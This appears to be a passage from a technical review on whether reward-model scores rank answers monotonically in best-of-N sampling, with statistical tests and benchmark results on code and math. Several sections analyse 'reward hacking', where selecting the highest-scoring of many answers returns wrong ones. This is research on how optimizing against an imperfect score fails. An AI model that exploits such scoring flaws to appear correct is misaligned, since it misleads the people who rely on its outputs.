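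2. Mark the stretches where the true curve could be straight, since noise can easily open a gap there. On these stretches, the curve is close both to its cover and to a straight line between two of its own points.
3. Resample the correct and the wrong answers separately, and measure the gap that resampling noise alone produces on those stretches.
4. Repeat many times, and reject monotonicity if the original gap is larger than 95% of the resampled ones.

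The tester also has to decide what counts as "close" in the second step. Beare and Shi recommend running simulations with an uninformative score and choosing the smallest tolerance that keeps the false-alarm rate near 5%.

One of the simulated violations would be easy to miss in practice, because its AUC is 0.83. With 200 correct and 200 wrong answers, the success rate is 87.5% in the top three eighths of the ranking, falls to 12.5% in the next eighth, rises back to 87.5% in the eighth below that, and is 12.5% in the rest. With the root-mean-square distance, the bootstrap threshold detected this violation about 80 percentage points more often than the fixed threshold, which therefore caught it no more than about a fifth of the time.

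### ROC curves from 1,000 answers to one question

A tester can also sample many answers to just a few prompts. Dorner and colleagues did this for a small set of problems, including the GSM8K problem with 1,000 rated answers described earlier. They used models from the Qwen3 and Llama families both to write the answers and to rate them. In some runs they averaged five ratings per answer, because single ratings take only a few distinct values.

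Tied scores leave gaps between the points of a ROC curve, and Dorner and colleagues join the points with straight lines. They show that this is equivalent to breaking ties by adding a random amount to each score, small enough that answers with different scores stay in the same order. Best-of-N accuracy doesn't change, because best-of-N also breaks ties at random. Adding this noise would also let a tester apply the area test, which assumes continuous scores, to a reward model with many ties.

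They used each estimated curve in the integral formula to predict best-of-N accuracy, then compared the prediction with the accuracy measured by repeatedly drawing N of the 1,000 answers. On one question answered by Llama-3.2-3B, the predictions were within one percentage point of the measured accuracy, even though one rater's curve was not fully concave.

The predictions and the measured accuracies came from the same 1,000 answers, so the close match mainly confirms the formula. It does not show how well a curve estimated from one sample predicts accuracy on new answers. To test that, one could estimate the curve from half the answers and measure best-of-N accuracy on the other half. The questions were also not a random sample, because Dorner and colleagues ran Qwen3-1.7B on the whole GSM8K test set and took the first questions it got wrong.

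### Testing many prompts at once

Testing 83 prompts at the 5% level would produce up to four false alarms on average, even if monotonicity holds on all of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the prompts, so a prompt is flagged only if its p-value is at most 0.0006. The AUC test can't reach that level on a prompt with one correct answer among 512, because even if the correct answer ranks last, the probability of that happening by chance is 1/512, or about 0.002. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged prompts, rather than the chance of any false alarm.

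Partial pooling makes better use of weak evidence by combining each prompt's AUC with the benchmark average. The variance of the observed AUCs minus their average sampling variance gives an estimate of τ², the true variance between prompts. Partial pooling then moves each AUC towards the mean, keeping a fraction τ²/(τ² + s²) of its distance from the mean, where s is that prompt's standard error.

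Suppose the mean AUC is 0.7, τ is 0.15, and two prompts both have an observed AUC of 0.2. If the first has 100 correct answers among 512, its adjusted AUC is 0.22, and the reward model almost certainly ranks its answers backwards. If the second has one correct answer, its adjusted AUC is 0.59. (These figures use the no-signal standard errors as an approximation.)

This adjustment assumes that hard and easy prompts have the same average AUC. If the reward model is worse on hard prompts, pooling will hide the problem by pulling their AUC estimates up towards those of the easy prompts. Pooling only prompts with similar base success rates is safer. You can estimate whole success-rate curves the same way, by fitting a common curve to each group and letting each prompt's curve depart from it only as far as that prompt's data support.

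A prompt that passes all these tests may still violate monotonicity. In Beare and Moon's simulations with 50 answers of each kind, the area test missed the rise and fall in the success rate 89% of the time. Reporting the largest fall consistent with the data is more informative. Suppose 40% of answers are correct in both the top tenth and the next tenth of a prompt's ranking. With 512 answers, each tenth contains about 51, and the 95% interval for the difference is 19 percentage points either way, so the true success rate could still be 19 points lower in the top tenth. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take about 7,400 answers per prompt.

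## Results of the checks on coding and math benchmarks

Dughmi and colleagues ran three of these checks on their own data: the rank curve, top-k coverage and the AUC for each prompt. The coding results fit monotonicity well. The math results fit it on average, but on nearly a third of the problems wrong answers tended to outscore right ones, perhaps partly by chance. Other groups have measured how well reward models rank code and math answers, though some of their figures mostly compare answers to different prompts.

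### The two test sets

As described earlier, the generator and reward model were Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and CodeScaler-8B for coding, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the last-step score of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B for math. Each generator produced 512 answers per problem at a temperature of 0.7. The coding problems were rated medium or hard and came from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. The math problems came from the February 2024 and February 2025 HMMT contests.

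| | LiveCodeBench | HMMT |
|---|---|---|
| Problems sampled | 329 | 60 |
| Solvable problems | 83 | 27 |
| Mean AUC | 0.865 | 0.597 |
| Median AUC | 0.915 | 0.609 |
| Lower and upper quartiles | 0.779 and 0.980 | 0.443 and 0.785 |
| Share of AUCs above 0.5 | 96% | 70% |

### Coding results

On the coding problems, the average success rate generally rose with score rank, although the rates at individual ranks were noisy. The top-scoring program was several times more likely to be correct than a random one. The k top-scoring programs for a problem also included a correct one more often than k randomly chosen programs did, even when k was 1.

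In the search experiment described earlier, the best fixed pair that used about as much compute as ADAP was 426 programs drawn and the 32 with the highest scores checked. Its coverage was 88%, the share of trials in which those 32 included a correct program.

The AUC was above 0.5 on 80 of the 83 problems, and the other three need not be failures. Suppose that every problem had a true AUC of 0.865 but only one correct program in its sample. If the scores of correct and wrong programs followed normal distributions with equal spread, about five of the 83 measured AUCs would fall below 0.5 by luck. These figures therefore give no clear sign that CodeScaler ranks programs backwards on any of the problems. (The paper calls the distribution of AUCs "right-skewed", but the mean is below the median, so the long tail is on the left.)

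Even with a high AUC, many wrong programs can rank near the top. If nearly all of a problem's 512 programs are wrong, an AUC of 0.915 means that a correct program has about 43 wrong ones above it on average. Checking several programs therefore helps a lot. Dughmi and colleagues used hindsight to choose how many programs to draw and how many to check in each trial, so as to do the least work. This meant drawing 92 programs on average and checking the top nine.

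### Math results

The averaged rank curve for math also has the shape that monotonicity predicts, and top-k coverage was above the random baseline throughout. But the scores were much less informative. On a problem where 10% of answers are correct, picking the higher-scoring of two answers raises accuracy by 6.6 percentage points if the AUC is 0.865, and by 1.7 points if it is 0.597.

With 27 problems, the mean AUC is also uncertain. The quartiles suggest a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the 95% interval for the mean is roughly 0.50 to 0.70. If the scores were unrelated to correctness, 19 or more of the 27 AUCs would be above 0.5 about 2.6% of the time. The scores probably carry some information about correctness on problems like these, but the evidence is weak.

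On the other eight problems, wrong answers outscored right ones at least as often as the reverse. About seven of them had an AUC below 0.443. How many of the eight are real failures depends on how many correct answers each problem had. If the true AUC were 0.6 on every problem and scores were again normally distributed, the measured AUC would fall below 0.5 about 36% of the time with one correct answer, 21% with five and 6% with twenty. Eight problems out of 27 is 30%, so chance could explain all eight if most problems had only a few correct answers.

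In the search experiment, the pair that needed the fewest answers, chosen with hindsight, drew 141 per problem on average. Finding the only correct answer among 512 takes 257 draws on average, so at most about 15 of the 27 problems can have had a single correct answer. Luck may therefore account for many of the eight low AUCs, but the figures are also compatible with the reward model ranking correct answers below incorrect ones on several problems. Separating the two explanations would require each problem's AUC and its number of correct answers.

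Dughmi and colleagues conclude that even a modest signal is enough to guide checking, but their HMMT figures cast doubt on this. Any pair that solves a trial must draw at least as far as the first correct answer, so that answer arrived after at most 140.7 draws on average. Checking each answer as it arrived, without using the scores, would take 11 units per answer, or at most 1,548 units per problem on average. ADAP, which used the scores, took 1,819.

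This doesn't mean that the ranking was useless, because part of ADAP's work comes from not knowing in advance how many answers to draw. With hindsight, checking the top 46 of 141 answers was enough on average. But on HMMT, checking everything would still have been better than using ADAP. On the coding problems, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 1,016 units for checking everything, compared with 748 for ADAP, so the scores may well have saved work.

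### What the AUCs leave open

The averaged curves support Dughmi and colleagues' claim that monotonicity holds in aggregate. The researchers also say their results validate monotonicity for individual prompts, but there they measured AUC, and an AUC above 0.5 is a weaker condition than monotonicity. The success rate could still fall over part of the score range on any of the 80 coding problems that passed.

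The highest scores are the hardest to check with the AUC and the rank curve. An earlier example had an AUC of 0.98 even though the top 1% of answers were all wrong. In a pool of 512 answers, the top 1% is about five. Those five have almost no effect on the AUC, and smoothing and averaging can hide them in the rank curve.

The evidence for other generators is even weaker. Dughmi and colleagues repeated the math experiment with Qwen2.5-14B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, using the same reward model. They say the ranking was monotone in every case, but they support this with search costs and show no rank curves or AUCs. The search costs were similar across generators, and the lowest-cost pair for each trial always had about a third of ADAP's search cost. Because all the policies relied on the same ranking, we can't tell from similar costs whether the success rate fell. Each of these generators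 also solved only 22 problems, so the standard error at a single rank could be as large as 10.7 percentage points.

All four generators are small open-weight models from 2024 or early 2025. Since h depends on the generator, the results may not hold for stronger models, whose mistakes may be harder to detect.

### Other measurements on code

Zhu and colleagues, who built CodeScaler, report an AUC of 0.879. This is close to the mean of 0.865 on LiveCodeBench, but the two figures measure different things. The researchers paired correct and incorrect programs at random, apparently without requiring both to be for the same problem. Their figure is therefore best read as pooled across problems, and differences in difficulty between problems may have raised it. The programs also came from Qwen3-8B-Base as it trained on DeepCoder, a set of 24,000 coding problems. CodeScaler's training pairs came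 from the same kind of run, so the test was easier than one with new problems and a new generator would be.

When the programs were grouped by problem, the top-scoring program in each group was correct 79.8% of the time. Without knowing what share of all the programs were correct, it is hard to say how much of this comes from the ranking. If every program in a group is correct, the top one will be correct whatever the scores are.

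Comparing with single samples is more informative. Zhu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write eight programs for each problem in HumanEval-X, a set of short programming tasks in five languages, and used CodeScaler to choose one of the eight.

| Language | One sample | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 30.7% | 34.8% |
| C++ | 28.0% | 33.2% |
| Java | 26.8% | 34.8% |
| JavaScript | 24.4% | 25.6% |
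| Go | 21.4% | 25.0% |

Using reward-model scores to select among programs for the same problem helped in all five languages. The gain ranged from 1.2 percentage points in JavaScript to 8.0 in Java, so a reward model's usefulness can vary widely even when the generator stays the same. These gains do not establish that a higher score always means a higher chance of being correct.

In *Scoring Verifiers*, Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) tested how well reward models rank programs written for the same problem. They asked GPT-4o for both correct and deliberately faulty programs, then ran each program on the problem's tests. For each problem, they chose five programs whose pass rates were spread as evenly as possible between the lowest available and 100%. Only one of the five passed every test. A reward model then scored all five. The two sets below, HE-R+ and MBPP-R+, come from HumanEval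 and MBPP, two older collections of short Python tasks.

| Reward model | Correct program ranked first, HE-R+ | Correct program ranked first, MBPP-R+ | Worst program ranked last, HE-R+ | Worst program ranked last, MBPP-R+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-7B | 68.3% | 70.9% | 62.8% | 40.5% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 77.4% | 74.9% | 53.5% | 39.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 60.4% | 69.6% | 53.7% | 39.4% |
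| Nemotron4-340B-Reward | 76.2% | 75.1% | 59.2% | 46.0% |

Random scores would rank the correct program first 20% of the time. The reward models did so 60% to 77% of the time, so the correct program landed in each of the other four places only 6% to 10% of the time on average. The models were much worse at ranking the worst program last, but this does not count against monotonicity. A program that fails one test and a program that fails nearly all of them both have a correctness label of 0, so their order does not affect h.

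These sets differ from what a generator would naturally produce. Ficek and colleagues removed programs that failed completely because of faults such as syntax errors. Keeping them would have made some of the choices easier. They also selected incorrect programs with a range of pass rates, whereas a real generator may make the same convincing mistake hundreds of times. Best-of-N with a large batch depends heavily on how the reward model scores such mistakes, which a test with five programs per problem cannot measure.

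### Pooled scores on math and mixed questions

*UniScale* reports a pooled AUC of 0.807 for its verifier, a process model with 1.5 billion parameters. The data include 504 answers to each of 210 questions, from three runs under each of 168 combinations of generator and search settings. At most one in 210 of the pairs used to compute the AUC compares two answers to the same question, and ranking all of those pairs backwards would lower the AUC by no more than 0.005. The AUC therefore measures almost entirely how well the verifier separates right answers to some questions from wrong answers to others. The pool also mixes six generators, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, each with its own h.

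*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* reports a pooled AUC of 0.799 for one measure of a language model's certainty about its own words. The AUC was only 0.583 for pairs of answers to the same question, compared with 0.801 for pairs from different questions. Pairs from different questions made up 99% of the total, so they almost completely determined the pooled figure. The AUC was higher between questions than within them in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and certainty measure. These measures are not reward-model scores, and a reward model trained on pairs of answers to the same problem might do better within questions. Still, a pooled AUC of 0.8 can occur even when scores rank the answers to any one question only slightly better than chance.

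Overlap between the scores of right and wrong answers can also mislead, because it can occur even when the relationship is monotonic, meaning that answers with higher scores are more likely to be right. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, found that the two sets of scores overlapped substantially on GSM8K, and that some right answers scored lower than wrong answers to the same problem.

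They then paired a random correct answer to each problem with the highest-scoring wrong answer, and kept the pair only if the correct answer scored at least 2 points higher. The two score distributions still overlapped heavily, even though the correct answer had the higher score in every remaining pair. The overlap came from differences between problems, since a correct answer to one problem can score lower than a wrong answer to another. It therefore reveals little about how well the reward model ranks answers to the same problem.

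### Ranking within a question on math and other subjects

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, tested whether results from math carry over to other subjects. They trained outcome and process models in two forms. The discriminative form outputs a score directly, while the generative form writes a critique and then a verdict, and its score comes from the probability of a "yes" verdict.

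The math check used 16 solutions per problem, sampled from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Best-of-N worked better with the discriminative process model than with the discriminative outcome model. With a 1.5-billion-parameter base, the outcome model did worse than majority voting, which ignores scores and returns the most common final answer. Both generative models beat both discriminative ones.

The reward models ranked differently on MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects including law, health and engineering. The discriminative outcome and process models performed about equally well, the generative process model did worse, and the generative outcome model did best overall. The kind of reward model that ranks math answers best is therefore not always best in other fields, so a test on HMMT is weak evidence about benchmarks in those fields.

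These best-of-N results compare answers within each question. Lee and colleagues also report F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that are accepted. They accepted every answer that scored above 0.5, whichever question it belonged to, so F1 depends on the scale of the scores. Halving every score would leave the rankings and monotonicity unchanged, but no answer would score above 0.5.

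On the HMMT test, Dughmi and colleagues used only the score of the last step. Lee and colleagues compared the last-step score with the minimum, average and product of the step scores, and found only marginal differences in performance, with the minimum slightly better overall. The last-step rule is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the weak HMMT results, although Lee and colleagues used different reward models and easier questions.

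Problem difficulty may be a more important reason. *HSRM* (2026) describes a reward model that uses a language model's internal activations to score an answer. When choosing among eight answers, the reward model beat simple heuristics, such as the generator's own confidence, on GSM8K and OlympiadBench with generators of every size tested. The comparison favoured the heuristics, because the researchers picked the best one for each dataset and generator after seeing the results. On AIME, a harder math contest, accuracy was low with every method, and the heuristics sometimes matched or beat the reward model.

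*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) reports the share of prompts on which right answers had a higher mean score than wrong ones, a measure similar to the share of AUCs above 0.5. The score is the log-probability of a judgment by a teacher language model, not the output of a trained reward model. Among prompts with both right and wrong answers in a sample of eight, the right ones had the higher mean on 83% of problems from GSM8K, 78% from KodCode (a synthetic coding set), and 90% from Spider (a set of database queries). A higher mean is the weakest of the conditions discussed earlier, yet it failed on 10% to 22% of these prompts, depending on the benchmark. With only eight answers per prompt, some of the failures must be due to luck.

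Sarkar and Baichoo show that a benchmark average can hide large differences between questions. They plotted best-of-N accuracy separately for each question, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to MATH500 problems and a single reward model. The average rose smoothly with N, but the curves for individual questions were spread over the whole range from 0 to 1. A curve near 0 can mean that the generator almost never solves the problem, or that it often does but the reward model prefers its wrong answers. The base success rate, where each curve starts, distinguishes the two cases.

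## Failure among the highest-scoring answers

As earlier examples showed, a reward model can prefer correct answers in most comparisons and still give its highest scores mainly to wrong ones. This can happen when the scores of wrong answers vary more than those of correct answers. Most wrong answers then score low, but a few score higher than almost any correct answer, and best-of-N selects those few when N is large.

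### A worked example with normal distributions

Suppose 30% of the answers to a prompt are correct. Scores for correct answers follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and scores for wrong answers follow one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. A random correct answer's score minus a random wrong answer's score then has mean 1 and standard deviation √(1² + 1.5²), or 1.80. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is 0.71.

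The likelihood ratio at score r is

L(r) = 1.5 · exp[r²/4.5 − (r − 1)²/2].

The success rate h(r) rises and falls with L(r), so it turns where the slope of log L is zero:

r/2.25 − (r − 1) = 0, which gives r = 1.8.

| Score | Success rate | Share of answers scoring higher |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.10 | 82% |
| 0 | 0.28 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.45 | 33% |
| 1.8 | 0.49 | 14% |
| 3 | 0.39 | 2.3% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.3% |
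| 5 | 0.05 | 0.03% |

For 86% of the answers, a higher score means a higher chance of being correct. Best-of-N accuracy rises from 30% with one sample to 39% with two, and peaks at 44% with six. It then falls to 36% with 32 samples and 27% with 100, which is worse than picking an answer at random. With 1,000 samples, it is about 10%.

With means μ_c and μ_w for correct and wrong answers, and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w, the turning point is

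r = (μ_c·σ_w² − μ_w·σ_c²)/(σ_w² − σ_c²).

If the wrong answers' scores have the larger spread, the success rate peaks at this point and falls above it. If the correct answers' scores have the larger spread, the success rate is lowest at this point, so it falls over the low scores and rises over the high ones. With two normal distributions of unequal spread, the success rate therefore always falls as the score rises over some range, but a very large N is harmful only if that range is at the high end.

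### The sample size at which wrong answers catch up

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* treats best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). When n is small, the means mostly decide which maximum is higher. As n grows, the second term takes over, and the side with the larger standard deviation pulls ahead. Setting the two maxima equal gives the crossover

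n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

In the example, n* is e², or about 7 samples. The best N is actually 6, but the close agreement is partly luck, because the formula leaves out the base success rate and relies on an approximation that is poor for small n. The paper presents n* only as a rough scale for the turn.

A small error in estimating either standard deviation can also change the predicted crossover, n*, by many orders of magnitude. If the wrong answers' standard deviation were 1.25 instead of 1.5, n* would be about 3,000. At 1.1, it would be larger than 10²¹.

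The paper distinguishes four patterns by how accuracy changes from one sample to two and as N grows without limit. The AUC determines whether accuracy rises or falls at first, and the upper tails of the two score distributions determine its limit.

| Pattern | From N = 1 to N = 2 | Limit as N grows | When it occurs with normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Accuracy rises | 100% | Correct answers have the higher mean and larger spread |
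| Delayed improvement | Accuracy falls | 100% | Correct answers have the lower mean and larger spread |
| Reward hacking | Accuracy rises | 0% | Correct answers have the higher mean and smaller spread |
| Steady decline | Accuracy falls | 0% | Correct answers have the lower mean and smaller spread |

If the spreads are equal, the side with the higher mean wins at every N. The paper also allows for a balanced case in which neither tail dominates and accuracy levels off between 0% and 100%.

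*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) had already described the same four patterns. It also states a theorem that allows at most one change of direction. This is too broad, because accuracy can change direction as often as the success rate does. Suppose the success rate is 0.1 in the bottom half of the ranking, 0.6 from there to the 99th percentile, and 0.2 above that, except in the top 0.001%, where it is 0.9. Accuracy then rises from 35% with one sample to 56% with ten, falls to 21% with 1,000, and rises to 90% with a million.

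One of their experiments tested the effect of scoring errors limited to the highest-scoring answers. They took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and set each score equal to the answer's true quality, except among the highest-scoring answers, where they reversed the relationship so that higher scores meant lower quality. As best-of-N chose from more answers, the true quality of its choice rose and then fell. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of answers, a softer selection rule did 10% better than best-of-N once N reached about 50.

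### Evidence from 10,000 answers per problem

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* compares the theory with real scores on 2,878 problem-generator pairs, with 10,000 answers for each pair. The problems come from MATH, GSM8K, MiniF2F (formal mathematics) and CodeContests (programming contests). Six reward models scored the answers.

They report the mean and variance of the scores that the six reward models gave to three sets of math answers, which makes 18 combinations. Correct answers had the higher mean score in all 18, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. Both exceptions were on MATH with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B.

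The researchers also compared the scores of correct and wrong answers to each problem. In 71% of cases, the correct answers had a higher mean score and a smaller spread, which leads to reward hacking if scores are normally distributed. Their figures imply that about 18% of cases fit steady improvement, 10% steady decline and 1% delayed improvement. If scores were normally distributed, accuracy would eventually collapse in about four out of five cases.

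Average accuracy was still rising at 8,192 samples for the four reward models with full results. Accuracy fell only in the cases the researchers classed as reward hacking.

| Reward model | All cases, N = 32 | All cases, N = 8,192 | Hacking cases, N = 32 | Hacking cases, N = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
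| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

In many cases, the crossover may lie beyond 8,192 samples. Putting the reported means and variances into the formula gives an n* of about 18 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 on GSM8K, but about 25,000 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B on MATH answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

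Variance can also overstate the danger, because it counts unusually low scores as well as high ones. On GSM8K, the wrong answers' scores were skewed towards low values with all six reward models. Much of their extra variance therefore came from very low-scoring answers, which best-of-N never picks. The normal distribution was often a poor fit too. On MATH answers from Pythia-12B, wrong answers' scores passed a standard test of fit to it between 9% and 45% of the time, depending on which of the four Skywork models scored them.

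The steep falls in the hacking cases also call for some caution. A random draw of 8,192 answers from 10,000 includes the highest-scoring one 82% of the time, so accuracy at that sample size depends mostly on whether that one answer to each problem is labeled correct. If the researchers picked these cases because their curves fell, in some of them the top answer will have been wrong by chance.

### How the shape of the errors matters

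Gui and colleagues explain failures at the top by treating a score as the answer's true quality plus an error. For a task with only right and wrong answers, let a correct answer have quality 1 and a wrong one quality 0. A correct answer reaches a score of s if its error is s − 1, while a wrong answer needs an error of s. If the error does not depend on correctness, the likelihood ratio is

L(s) = (density of errors at s − 1)/(density of errors at s).

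How strongly an extreme score indicates a correct answer therefore depends on how much rarer the slightly larger error is. The table shows the success rate at three scores when 30% of answers overall are correct.

| Distribution of errors | Score 2 | Score 4 | Score 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0.66 | 0.93 | Above 0.99 | 1 |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
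| Student's t, three degrees of freedom | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 if correct and 1.5 if wrong | 0.49 | 0.20 | Below 0.01 | 0 |

A wrong answer needs a larger error than a correct one to reach the same high score. If errors are normally distributed, that larger error becomes relatively rarer as the score rises, so an extreme score is strong evidence that the answer is correct. If errors follow a Laplace distribution, the density falls by the same factor with every step, so beyond a certain point a higher score adds no further evidence. Student's t distribution has heavy tails, so very large errors are almost as common as slightly smaller ones. An extreme score is then almost no evidence of correctness, and the success rate among such answers returns to the base rate.

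Gui and colleagues prove that, for independent errors, the success rate is guaranteed never to fall, whatever the mix of true qualities, if and only if the logarithm of the error density is concave. Normal and Laplace errors meet this condition, but heavy-tailed errors do not. If even a tiny share of otherwise normal errors come from a heavy-tailed distribution, the success rate at the top eventually returns to the base rate.

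In the table's last row, the spread of the errors depends on correctness, as in the worked example. The difference in spread changes the logarithm of L in proportion to s², while the difference in means changes it in proportion to s, so the spread matters more at extreme scores. This is how normally distributed errors can make best-of-N worse than a random pick.

Errors that don't depend on correctness cannot do this, no matter how heavy their tails are. With such errors, correct answers have the same score distribution as wrong ones, but shifted up by 1. Correct answers' scores are therefore stochastically larger, which, as shown earlier, keeps best-of-N accuracy at or above the base success rate.

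Gui and colleagues checked these predictions in the simulations described earlier, where true quality ranged from −1.73 to 1.73 with an average of 0. With the heaviest tails (2.5 degrees of freedom) and a correlation of 0.5 between score and quality, the quality of the chosen answer peaked at N = 12 and had fallen by 0.50 at N = 512. Raising the correlation to 0.95 moved the peak to N = 32 and reduced the fall to 0.30. With Laplace errors, quality levelled off and did not reliably decline.

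Separate simulations used normally distributed errors whose spread was largest for the worst answers. At correlations of 0.5 to 0.8, quality peaked between N = 4 and N = 32 and then fell by as much as 1.94. That drop is larger than the gap between the best possible answer and the average one, so the chosen answers were worse than a random pick. At a correlation of 0.8, the better answer still had the higher score in 83% of pairs.

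### Six failures in PPE, all on code

Gui and colleagues reanalysed PPE, the public pool with 32 labelled answers per prompt, to see how often real reward models fail among their highest-scoring answers. They covered 13 reward models on five benchmarks, for 65 combinations. For each combination, they compared the success rate of each prompt's four highest-scoring answers with the average for all 32. The top four did worse than average in six combinations, all on MBPP-Plus, a benchmark of Python tasks.

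The table gives the results for those six. Rank accuracy is how often a correct answer outscores a wrong one to the same prompt. For the last column, the researchers chose the best N on half of the prompts, measured how much less accurate N = 32 was than that N on the other half, and then swapped the halves. All figures except rank accuracy and the best N are in percentage points.

| Reward model | Rank accuracy | Top four compared with average | Best N | Loss from best N to N = 32 | Loss on held-out prompts (95% interval) |
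|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 0.537 | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 | 5.9 (2.4 to 9.3) |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.514 | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 | 3.9 (0.1 to 7.8) |
| Starling-RM-7B-alpha | 0.387 | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 | 16.5 (12.8 to 20.2) |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.464 | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 (0.2 to 8.8) |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.452 | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 | 17.1 (13.2 to 21.3) |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 0.477 | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 | 7.6 (3.0 to 11.9) |

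After correction for testing many combinations, the held-out losses remained statistically significant for Eurus, Starling, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron. Only Eurus had a statistically reliable rise followed by a fall, with an interval of 1.8 to 10.0 points for the drop. For the four models whose best N is 1, any selection by score lowered accuracy.

Four of the six reward models ranked wrong answers above correct ones more often than the reverse, and the other two were barely better than chance, so these models ranked poorly overall, not only at the top. Their top-scoring answers were correct less often than randomly picked ones, which heavy-tailed errors alone cannot explain. The errors must have depended on whether the answer was correct.

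The failures also depended on which model wrote the programs. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote them, the four that Eurus scored highest were 13.0 points more accurate than average. When Claude 3 Haiku wrote them, the top four were 12.7 points less accurate than average, and accuracy fell by 17.8 points from its peak to N = 32. The top-scoring programs from the other five reward models were also more accurate than average for some generators and less accurate for others.

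PPE came out in 2024, so the results for its 13 reward models may not hold for newer ones. CodeScaler, the 2026 model discussed earlier, ranked programs much better on harder problems. PPE's pools also have only 32 answers each. The top four are the top 12.5%, so a reward model could pass this test even if its top 1% of answers were mostly wrong.

### Rank accuracy predicted the failures equally well

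A measure that looks only at the top of the ranking should predict these failures better than one that averages over all pairs. The evidence for this in PPE is weak. Gui and colleagues split the prompts for each of the 65 combinations in half, which gave 130 tests. In nine of them, an N chosen on one half clearly beat N = 32 on the other. Eight were on MBPP-Plus and one was on GPQA.

The researchers then measured how well statistics from the first half separated these nine cases from the other 121. The success rate of the top four answers relative to the average had an AUC of 0.983, and rank accuracy had an AUC of 0.972. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.003 to 0.042, so the data do not show that either is better. Both worked because the reward models that failed among the highest-scoring answers also ranked answers poorly overall.

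The spread of the highest scores can be measured without correctness labels, but its AUC was 0.355, worse than guessing. A wide spread of high scores doesn't show whether the answers that received them are correct.

Rank accuracy would be less useful for a reward model that ranks most answers well and fails only at the top, as in the worked example. The simulations show such failures are possible, but none of the six in PPE was of this kind.

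### A failure on MATH that depended on the input format

Gui and colleagues found a clearer contrast between overall ranking accuracy and correctness among the top-scoring answers in their MATH500 pool of answers written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the Tulu-3 8B reward model scored the answers without the questions, correct answers outscored wrong ones 58% of the time, but the top-scoring 1% were correct less often than average. Best-of-N accuracy also declined after an early peak. It showed no statistically reliable decline when the model was given the questions too.

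Removing the question also changed the format of the input, so the result doesn't by itself show that the reward model needs the question. Normally the question is the user's message and the answer is the assistant's reply, but here the answer became the user's message. To separate the two changes, the researchers kept the normal format and either replaced the question with the words "Question omitted" or paired each answer with the wrong question.

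| Input to Tulu-3 8B | Rank accuracy | Top 1% compared with average, points | Peak N | Fall from peak to N = 256, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 0.741 | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| Answer alone | 0.581 | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 (3.2 to 8.8) |
| Question omitted, normal format | 0.698 | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Wrong question, normal format | 0.613 | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0 (−1.4 to 3.4) |

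With the normal format restored, the decline was no longer statistically reliable, even though the reward model still was not given the question. The missing question therefore cannot by itself explain the failure, and the changed format may be largely responsible. Someone who sends answers to a reward model in the wrong format could cause a similar failure without noticing, because correct answers would still score higher on average.

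Removing the question did not always make best-of-N accuracy decline. On GSM8K, Tulu-3 8B had a rank accuracy of only 0.569 when it scored answers without the question, but its best-of-N accuracy did not reliably decline. Three Skywork reward models showed no reliable decline on either benchmark, with or without the question.

### What a finite pool of answers can't rule out

K answers per prompt are enough to estimate best-of-N accuracy for any N up to K, but not to rule out a drop in accuracy at larger N. Gui and colleagues prove that, for any reward model and any K, there could be another reward model whose accuracy is almost the same for every N up to K but eventually falls to the base rate as N grows. The two models differ only at the top of the ranking, in a fraction of answers too small to noticeably affect accuracy until N exceeds K.

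Suppose the highest-scoring 0.01% of a generator's answers to a prompt are all wrong. A pool of 512 answers has a 5% chance of including one of them. On a benchmark with 100 such prompts, one of these wrong answers would rank first in about five pools, which is hard to distinguish from the reward model's ordinary mistakes. But with 10,000 samples per prompt, best-of-N would return one of them 63% of the time.

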